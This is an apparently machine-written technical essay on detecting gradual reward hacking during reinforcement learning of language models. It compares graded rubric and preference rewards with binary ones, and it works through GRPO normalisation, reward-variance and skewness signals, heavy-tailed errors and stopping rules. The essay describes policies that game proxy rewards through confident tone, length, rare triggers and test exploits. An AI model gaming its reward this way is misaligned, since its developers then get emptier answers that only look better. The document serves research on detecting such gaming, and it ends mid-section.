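# Detecting gradual reward hacking when proxy rewards are graded rather than binary

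## Proxy rewards, graded and binary, and what it means to detect gaming early

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when the reward keeps rising because the system has found ways to score well that have little to do with what its designers wanted. Some of these ways are single tricks that either work or fail, while others are matters of degree, such as a slightly longer answer or a slightly more confident tone. Matters of degree are harder to catch during training because no single output contains an act that a filter could forbid.

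The policy is the model being trained. Formally, it is a probability distribution over outputs for a given input, or over actions if the model controls a robot or plays a game. A rollout is one sampled output, or one complete episode of a game. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual loop, in which the policy writes completions to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the policy slightly. The loop often runs for thousands of batches or more, so a behaviour that earns only slightly more reward can still become pronounced.

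The true reward measures what the designers want. Nobody can compute it for open-ended work, so training uses a measurable stand-in called a proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines reward misspecification as any failure of the proxy to rank outputs in the same order as the true reward. A proxy that scores every answer two marks too high does no harm, because the order stays the same.

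A graded reward has many possible values, and each small step towards what the judge favours can raise the score slightly. Suppose a judge marks essays out of ten and favours confident prose. A writer who deletes one "perhaps" gains a tenth of a mark, and one who deletes them all gains half a mark, whether or not the claims deserve the confidence. A binary reward has only two values, as when a programmer earns one point if their code passes every test and nothing otherwise. Code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers earns the full point, but code that does this for only some of the tests and fails the rest earns nothing.

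A graded reward can still be exploited in discrete ways. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models on a graded reward, the fraction of tests passed, but the exploits available to the models were discrete. In one, the program returns an object that counts as equal to any value, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created a mixed case by adding a fixed, unearned bonus to a graded score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Such a feature is a discrete trigger because it is either present or absent. It need not spread through a policy in the same way as a slow drift in tone, even when both affect a graded total.

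### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ in a given environment, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

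$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no plan that scores higher on it leaves the owner worse off.

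Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (which may choose actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. Practically every proxy in use is therefore hackable, so a developer learns little about a particular training run from knowing that its proxy is hackable.

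The definition also doesn't involve time. A proxy is hackable if the policy set contains two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. This leaves open whether training will ever make that switch, at what step, and how fast. Skalse and colleagues explicitly assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes, which is what detection is concerned with, and they warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

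### Where graded rewards are in use

The oldest large-scale use of graded proxy rewards in language models is the reward model trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a model learns to score each response so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would choose. The policy then trains against that score. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues lists an authoritative tone and tidy formatting among the features that tended to win approval in the comparisons and that a policy can later supply more easily than substance.

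Rubric scores are newer. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a second language model, the judge, decides which of them a response meets. By August 2026 *Rubric Dropout* (2026) could describe this as a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the arithmetic. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for a virtue and negative for a fault, and the judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds and $0$ if it does not. The reward is

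$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Take a medical question with three criteria: the response names the likely diagnosis (weight 5), tells the patient when to seek urgent care (weight 3), and recommends a needless drug (weight −2). A response that gives the diagnosis, omits the advice on urgent care and recommends no drug scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If a lenient judge accepts "see a doctor if you are worried" as advice on urgent care, the score becomes 1.0. Each verdict is a yes or a no, but over a long rubric the total moves in small steps, and a policy can climb them by becoming slightly better at looking complete.

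How much the proxy reward can rise depends on which judge assigns it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics under five judges and found that the resulting scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone.

Control tasks, where a program steers a robot or a simulated vehicle, have a longer history of graded rewards. Engineers often shape the reward in these tasks, rewarding progress towards the goal as well as arrival, because a learner rewarded only on arrival may never reach the goal. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

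### GRPO and KL divergence

Many of the experiments on rubric rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy produces a group of rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, and Lambert's textbook explains that this is why it often runs with many more samples per prompt. Four essays marked 6, 7, 7 and 8 receive advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and so do four essays marked 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so when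 the essays in a group are otherwise equally good, a tenth of a mark for a confident phrase earns as much advantage as a full mark would in a more varied group. The trainer already computes this standard deviation at every step, so monitoring it takes almost no extra computation.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a frozen copy of its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ it is

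$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over outputs $y$ that the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the policy abandoned half of its original outputs by probability and doubled the chance of the rest, it would be log 2, or about 0.69. Trainers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the objective to restrain drift, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes GRPO with such a penalty. As a monitor it has an obvious weakness, since it registers how far the policy has moved and not whether it moved towards better answers or emptier ones. Lambert adds that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off altogether.

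### Onset, alarm and lead time

Suppose a developer trains a model to write essays, using a judge model's mark out of ten as the proxy reward. After the run, a panel of careful examiners re-marks samples from several points in training on the same scale, and their marks stand in for the true reward. Experimenters call such a stand-in "gold", though it is only a better measurement than the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues, who used three frontier models as their panel, treat it as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. The reward gap is the mean proxy reward minus the mean true reward.

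| Training step | Mean proxy mark | Mean gold mark | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| 400 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 600 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Onset is the step at which gaming begins under a stated definition. If the developer defines it as the first step where the gap reaches half a mark, onset here is step 400. An alarm occurs when whatever signal a monitor reads crosses the monitor's own threshold. Lead time is the number of steps from alarm to onset, so a monitor that fires at step 340 has a lead time of 60. Lead time is negative when the alarm comes after onset, so a monitor that fires at step 460 has a lead time of −60.

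A false alarm is an alarm that is not followed by onset. Suppose the monitor also fires at step 120 because the prompts in that stretch of the data happened to be easy. A generous scorer could count this as a warning 280 steps before onset. To prevent that, an evaluation has to fix a window beforehand and count an alarm as a success only if onset follows within, for example, 150 steps. It also has to include clean runs, in which no gaming occurs. Otherwise, a monitor that fires at step 1 of every run would score best.

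Lead time also depends on how the developer defines onset. If the definition required a gap of one full mark, onset would fall at step 500, and the alarm at step 340 would have a lead time of 160 steps with no change to the monitor. The effect is just as large in real runs. In one run that Wang, Hao and colleagues studied, onset fell anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the thresholds chosen. They also score detectors by absolute distance from onset, so a detector that is 20 steps early gets the same score as one that is 20 steps late. This is a fair test of how well a detector dates onset after the fact, but a developer who wants to stop a run in time also needs to know whether the detector was early or late.

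### Four views on what to watch

Proponents of monitoring the spread of rewards argue that gaming changes their variance or the shape of their distribution while the average still looks healthy. rlwatch, a Python package for monitoring training runs, takes this approach and raises alarms when the variance jumps or the rewards split into two clusters. Sceptics reply that no statistic of the proxy reward can separate gaming from honest improvement, because both raise the scores and either may widen or narrow their spread. Others would score the same rollouts with a second evaluator, stronger than the proxy or independent of it, and treat growing disagreement between the two as the warning. A fourth group would examine the policy's activations or the probabilities it assigns, looking for signs that it has learned what the proxy will accept before it acts on that knowledge often.

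Whether onset is gradual matters most to the first of these proposals. A sudden exploit can split the rewards into two groups, but a slow drift may shift all of them together, and according to *Reward mean drift* in the package's own documentation, slow gaming does not make the variance spike. A signal may also not be specific to gaming, and could move just as much in a run where the model was simply getting better. The methods also differ in how early their signals can appear. If onset means a gap between the proxy and a gold score, a developer who watches that gap gets no lead time unless the alarm threshold is below the onset threshold, which makes false alarms more likely. A signal from inside the model could in principle appear sooner, if what it detects precedes the gaming rather than just accompanying it.

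## How exploitation grows under a graded reward and under a discrete trigger

With an idealised model of training, we can calculate how fast gaming spreads and how the distribution of rewards changes as it does. The same equations cover discrete triggers and graded traits, but the variance of the rewards behaves differently in the two cases. This difference matters when using the variance to detect gaming.

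### Rewards as exponential weights

Let training maximise the mean proxy reward minus a penalty on KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{b}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The number $b$ is the optimisation pressure. When it is small, the penalty dominates and the policy stays near its starting point. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, note that this problem has exactly one solution,

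$$\pi_b(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{b\, r(y)}}{Z(b)},$$

where $Z(b)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. At $b = 0$ this is the starting policy. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out, letting $b$ grow without limit gives plain reward maximisation over whatever the starting policy could already produce. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the same formula to compare two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities is the starting ratio times the exponential of their reward difference, scaled by the pressure. If one output scores a mark higher than another, each extra unit of $b$ multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

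The logarithm of an output's probability changes with $b$ at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_b[r]$, so outputs that score above the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Now take any quantity $f(y)$, such as an answer's length, and average it over the policy's outputs:

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[f] = \mathbb{E}_b\big[f\,(r - \mathbb{E}_b[r])\big] = \text{Cov}_b(f, r).$$

Covariance is positive when outputs with a high $f$ tend to have a high $r$. Longer answers therefore become more common if they currently score higher, whether or not their length caused the higher score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this rule as a lemma. In the special case $f = r$, the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the proxy reward's variance.

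### When true quality begins to fall

Split the proxy reward into true quality $t$ and an unearned bonus $u$, so that $r = t + u$. The covariance rule gives

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[t] = \text{Var}_b(t) + \text{Cov}_b(t,u), \qquad \frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[u] = \text{Var}_b(u) + \text{Cov}_b(t,u).$$

Mean true quality $t$ falls when $\text{Cov}(t,u)$ is below $-\text{Var}(t)$, where $u$ is the bonus. The reward gap, which is the mean of $u$, can grow long before that. If bonus and quality are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the means of $t$ and $u$ rise together.

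True quality falls when $\rho < -\sigma_t/\sigma_u$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and bonus, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of quality, and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the bonus. A correlation cannot go below −1, so true quality falls only if the bonus varies more from output to output than quality does. This condition is hard to meet early in training, because some answers are much better than others. For example, if $\sigma_u$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, the correlation has to be below −0.5. Once the policy writes answers of nearly equal quality and $\sigma_t$ has shrunk to 0.02, the correlation only has to be below −0.1.

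True quality can rise and then fall as $b$ increases, as a policy that writes three kinds of essay shows. Plain essays have a true quality and a proxy mark of 0, sound essays score 1 on both, and flashy essays have a true quality of 0 but a proxy mark of 2. The policy starts with 60% plain, 39.9% sound and 0.1% flashy essays. At first, sound essays replace plain ones, and mean true quality rises from 0.40 to a peak of 0.89 at $b = 3.2$, where only 5.5% of essays are flashy. It then falls to 0.72 at $b = 5$ and 0.29 at $b = 6.9$.

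Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the same condition to find a stopping point for soft best-of-$n$, a related procedure that draws $n$ responses from a fixed model and picks one with exponential weights. They show that true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy reaches zero. Finding that point requires a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. They also state that the average of any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as pressure rises. This claim is too strong. If proxy scores are normally distributed and true quality rises and falls like a sine wave as the proxy score increases, average true quality also rises and falls repeatedly as pressure increases. Under exponential weighting, average true quality does have a single peak if true quality rises once and then falls as the proxy score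 increases.

### A discrete trigger

Suppose each output has an ordinary score with a variance of 0.04, and a trigger, unrelated to that score, adds a bonus of 1. The starting policy uses the trigger in 0.1% of outputs. Write $p$ for the share of outputs that contain it. The exponential weights give

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.001}{0.999} + b \approx -6.9 + b.$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the trigger. It rises linearly with $b$, so $p$ follows an S-curve that passes one half at about $b = 6.9$. The trigger adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the rewards. If the variance of the ordinary score stays at 0.04, the score's mean rises by 0.04 per unit of pressure.

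| Pressure $b$ | Outputs using the trigger | Gain in mean reward from the trigger | Gain from the ordinary score | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.089 |
| 6 | 28.8% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| 6.9 | 49.8% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.290 |
| 8 | 74.9% | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.082 |

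At $b = 3.8$, about 4.2% of outputs use the trigger and total variance reaches 0.08, double the ordinary variance. By then the trigger has added only 0.04 to the mean reward, while the ordinary score has added 0.15. A developer watching only the mean would see what looks like healthy progress. The variance peaks when half the outputs use the trigger, then falls back close to its starting value once nearly all of them do. A monitor that checks variance only late in the run can therefore miss both the rise and the fall.

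These figures depend on the size of the bonus relative to ordinary variation. If the ordinary variance were 0.25, total variance would not double until half the outputs used the trigger. If the bonus were only 0.1, the trigger would need ten times the pressure to appear in half the outputs, and it would add at most 0.0025 to the variance. With an ordinary variance of 0.04, that is a 6% increase, which a monitor could easily mistake for noise.

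Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a harmful version. Their policy has one good output, worth 0, and several bad ones, worth −1, which the judge overrates and scores above the good one by a margin $\gamma$. If bad outputs have a combined starting probability $\varepsilon$, they reach one half at

$$b = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 6.9 again for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these values, the judge's scores on samples from the starting policy are too high by an average of only 0.002. A check of the judge before training would probably pass it.

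### A graded reward

Now let the proxy reward follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{br}$ and completing the square in the exponent gives

$$e^{-(r-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\, e^{br} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-\mu-b\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This is another normal density, with mean $\mu + b\sigma^2$ and the same variance. Training shifts the distribution upwards without changing its shape, however much pressure it applies.

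The same holds when quality and bonus are jointly normal, and true quality can fall throughout. For example, if $\text{Var}(t) = 0.01$, $\text{Var}(u) = 0.07$ and $\text{Cov}(t,u) = -0.02$, the proxy reward has variance 0.04. Each unit of pressure raises the mean proxy reward by 0.04, but it does so by raising the mean bonus by 0.05 while lowering mean true quality by 0.01. An honest run with no bonus, $\text{Var}(t) = 0.04$ and the same starting mean would have exactly the same distribution of proxy rewards at every level of pressure.

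Real reward distributions are seldom exactly normal, and a general rule says when the variance moves. Write $m$ for the mean reward. Applying the covariance rule to $r^2$ gives

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_b[r^2] = \mathbb{E}_b[r^3] - m\,\mathbb{E}_b[r^2].$$

The variance is $\mathbb{E}_b[r^2] - m^2$, and $m^2$ changes at the rate $2m\,\text{Var}_b(r)$. Subtracting,

$$\frac{d}{db}\,\text{Var}_b(r) = \mathbb{E}_b[r^3] - 3m\,\mathbb{E}_b[r^2] + 2m^3 = \mathbb{E}_b\big[(r-m)^3\big].$$

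The right-hand side is the third central moment, which measures skewness. It is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high scores, negative when it has a long tail of low scores, and zero when the distribution is symmetric. The variance of rewards therefore changes only when the rewards are skewed. A rare trigger produces extreme positive skew because a few outputs score far above the rest. For the trigger alone, the third central moment is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which changes sign at $p = 1/2$, where the variance peaks.

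Graded gaming can also raise the variance if the trait that earns the bonus has a skewed distribution. Suppose a judge rewards length, and the bonuses follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, so most answers earn little and a few earn a lot. At $b = 5$, the mean bonus doubles to 0.2 and the variance quadruples from 0.01 to 0.04, even though no output contains a distinct trick.

When scores crowd under a ceiling, their spread shrinks instead. Suppose rubric totals start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.083. At $b = 5$ the mean is 0.81 and the variance 0.033, and at $b = 10$ they are 0.90 and 0.010. Once most outputs score near the top, the few poor ones form a tail on the low side, so the third central moment is negative and the variance falls. This happens whether or not the policy deserved its high scores. Some advocates of monitoring spread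 expect variance to rise through a different mechanism called critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point recovers slowly from disturbances.

### Where real training leaves this path

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls exponential weighting an idealised form of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. Actual runs with GRPO or the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) only approximate it. Calculating $Z(b)$ would require summing over every text the model could write. PPO and GRPO instead take many small steps based on sampled rollouts, so $b$ is not a count of training steps, and a run can pass through policies that the formula never produces.

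Sampling matters most for rarely used triggers. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of using a trigger, and receives a reward of 1 for using it and 0 otherwise. Under exponential weighting, the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Under plain gradient ascent on mean reward, they rise at the rate $p(1-p)$, because a policy that rarely tries the trigger has few chances to learn from it. If the trigger's frequency starts at 0.1% and rises to one half, the climb from 4.2% to one half takes up 45% of the path with exponential weights. With gradient ascent, it takes up only 3% of the time, after a long period of little apparent change. The S-curve in the table therefore probably understates how abruptly a rare exploit takes hold in practice.

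Binary rewards expose another gap. A checker that accepts wrong answers gives them the same reward as right ones, so exponential weighting multiplies both by the same factor. If one accepted answer in ten was wrong at the start, one in ten remains wrong at every level of pressure, and correctness rises along with the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how the share can grow anyway in a model whose outputs depend on common parameters. They treat training as gradient ascent in continuous time and follow $z$, the log-odds that an accepted answer is wrong:

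$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers the checker accepts, and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The vectors $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of wrong accepted answers, right answers and rejected answers, respectively. The first term is positive when the parameter changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted answers over right ones. For instance, a model that learns to write code in the format the tests expect might also get better at exploiting the tests. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so gaming can reinforce itself. Moya and colleagues add that the directions change during training,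 so continued growth isn't certain.

The share of correct answers falls when $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of answers ($p = 0.8$) and a tenth of those are wrong ($q = 0.1$). If $q$ stays fixed, a rise of one percentage point in acceptance adds 0.9 points of correct answers. For the share of correct answers to fall instead, $q$ must rise by more than about 1.1 points over the same interval.

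Training can also stall. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a policy trained by gradient steps can stay for a long time near a bad output with a mediocre proxy score, even though better-scoring outputs exist. Under exponential weighting, such an output loses probability as soon as the policy's average proxy reward exceeds the output's score. A plateau in the proxy reward during a real run may be a stall of this kind.

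### What GRPO adds

GRPO gives no update when every rollout in a group receives the same reward, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes for groups in which every answer is correct. Under a binary reward, a policy that passes every test on a prompt therefore learns nothing more from it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) quantifies this for binary rewards: if $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which also sets the size of the update.

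Graded rewards rarely tie, and GRPO can turn a small difference between them into a large advantage. For example, if four essays have proxy marks of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, their mean is 0.91 and their standard deviation is about 0.017. GRPO therefore assigns advantages of −0.58 to the first three and +1.73 to the fourth. Marks of 0, 0, 0 and 1 produce the same advantages, so an unearned 0.04 is reinforced as strongly as the only correct answer in a group of failures.

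Binary rewards limit this magnification. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) calculates that a mixed group of up to 16 pass-or-fail rewards has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies one mixed group at most about twice as much as another. Continuous rewards have no such minimum standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so a lead of a thousandth of a mark counts as much as a lead of ten marks.

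Reducing the weight on a gameable part of the reward may not help either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents that receive a small reward for making good predictions in addition to the reward for finishing the task. In groups where every attempt fails, the prediction reward is the main source of difference between rollouts, and dividing by the spread of rewards within the group cancels whatever weight the designer gave it. Agents collapsed at every weight tested across a tenfold range. A designer who halves the weight on tone in a rubric would have the same problem in any group of essays that tie on everything else.

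*Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses the term "illusory advantage" for what happens when GRPO magnifies the differences between near-identical scores, and attributes reward hacking in image generation to it. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also argues that normalisation overstates advantages, and suggests filtering out prompts whose rewards barely vary. Some of the magnified differences are only noise, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that this problem is worst on prompts with low reward variance. Over thousands of steps, a judge's tiny but consistent bias towards confident prose is more dangerous than a larger random error. The bias pushes the policy in the same direction each time, whereas random errors push it in different directions from one prompt to the next and partly cancel out.

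Removing the division weakens this effect but has drawbacks. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), training on graded rewards improved faster and reached a higher peak reward without the division, though a higher proxy reward does not prove that the answers were better. By contrast, in *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained to call software tools got the format right 76% of the time with the division and never without it. Ge, Yin and colleagues argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division adapts the step size to each prompt and speeds up learning. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that dropping it gives less weight to hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right. The harm from dividing also depends on how much the spread of rewards differs between prompts. In some of the simulated control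 tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, most groups had standard deviations within a factor of about three of one another, and the division made little difference to the final scores.

The division also changes how a rare trigger spreads. In the single-number example above, with very large groups, it changes the growth rate of the log-odds from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the climb from 4.2% to 50% takes 15% of the time rather than 3%. Small groups seldom contain the trigger. At a frequency of 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate that for groups of eight with binary rewards the gradient vanishes below a success rate of 8.3%. They were studying correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to an exploit.

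### Why true reward can rise first and then fall

In the jointly normal case, true quality either rises or falls at a constant rate and never reverses direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why a reversal is common. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Together the points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction.

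Training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart and the point starts inside the solid, true reward rises at first. Eventually the point reaches a face and can't go further in that direction, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

The same thing happens in two dimensions to a writer with ten hours to divide between checking facts ($x$) and polishing prose ($y$). Suppose true quality is $2x + y$ but the judge awards $x + 2y$, which puts the two directions 37 degrees apart. The writer starts with an hour on each, then adds one hour of checking for every two of polishing, the proportion the judge favours. True quality rises from 3 to 13.7 by the time the ten hours are full, because the two activities don't compete while there are spare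 hours. After that, the writer can raise the judge's score only by moving hours from checking to polishing. When all ten hours go to polishing, the judge's score has risen from 16.3 to 20 and true quality has dropped to 10.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The rule stops training as soon as the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector, where $\theta$ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the proxy and true directions. Before that point, no true reward within that angle of the proxy can be falling. In the writer's case, the proxy vector has length 2.24 and $\theta$ is 37 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 per unit while there are hours to spare and 0.71 once there are none, so the rule stops the writer at the peak. A developer who wrongly believed the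 angle was at most 15 degrees would set the threshold at 0.58, which is too low to stop the writer from polishing to the end.

The rule therefore requires a bound on how wrong the proxy is, instead of knowledge of the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this bound from how the designers obtained the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward. In their experiments on small artificial worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, true reward dropped after an initial rise in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented all of these drops, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall. For a language model, the developer would also have to measure distance in a space with one dimension for every possible choice of word in every possible context,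 which nobody can do exactly.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine a case in which the exponential weights break down. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. Formally, the unearned bonus $u$ is heavy-tailed if, for every $a > 0$, $e^{as}\Pr(u > s)$ grows without limit as $s$ increases. When the proxy reward has such a tail, $Z(b)$ is infinite at any positive pressure, and the penalised objective has no best policy.

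Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, by producing extremely high-scoring outputs a tiny fraction of the time. Suppose the chance of exceeding a score $s$ is $1/s^3$, so that scores above 1,000 come up once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises its mean reward by at least 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.013. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, the same rise in the mean would require a KL divergence of 0.5. The other 999 outputs are no better than before. A monitor of KL divergence would hardly register the change. The variance of rewards, however, would rise by around a thousand or more, so this kind of gaming resembles a discrete trigger with an enormous bonus.

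Kwa and colleagues show that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality itself is light-tailed with no upper bound. The covariance rule implies the same result, since true quality rises at the rate $\text{Var}(t)$ when $\text{Cov}(t,u) = 0$. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence probably fails in practice, and it is not enough for the result that errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, only outputs of middling quality have errors. Selecting for extreme scores then picks middling outputs whose errors inflate their scores, so true quality stays middling however strict the selection.

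To test whether actual reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were approximately normally distributed, with a slight skew towards low scores. By the third-moment rule, their variance should shrink slightly at the start of training. Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward at a KL divergence of about 13, whereas the theorem describes large gains at a small KL divergence. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the search covered a minute part of the possible texts and tested rewards rather than errors.

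*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) applied a power transformation to a reward model's scores to make their tails heavy. Under KL control, the gold reward rose with the proxy at first and then declined. The gold reward followed the proxy more closely under a penalty based on higher-order Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily.

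A rubric total between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail in this sense, and Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward among the remedies. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies the corresponding property for a proxy with a maximum, which is how many of the starting policy's outputs already score close to that maximum. If very few do, those few can dominate the result of optimisation, and an overrated output among them can spread much as the trigger did.

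## The case for reading early warnings from the spread of rewards

In the worked example of a discrete trigger, the variance of the rewards doubled while the mean still looked normal, which is a good reason to monitor the spread of rewards. Monitoring variance takes almost no extra work and doesn't require the true reward, so a team with nobody to re-mark its model's essays could still use it as a warning.

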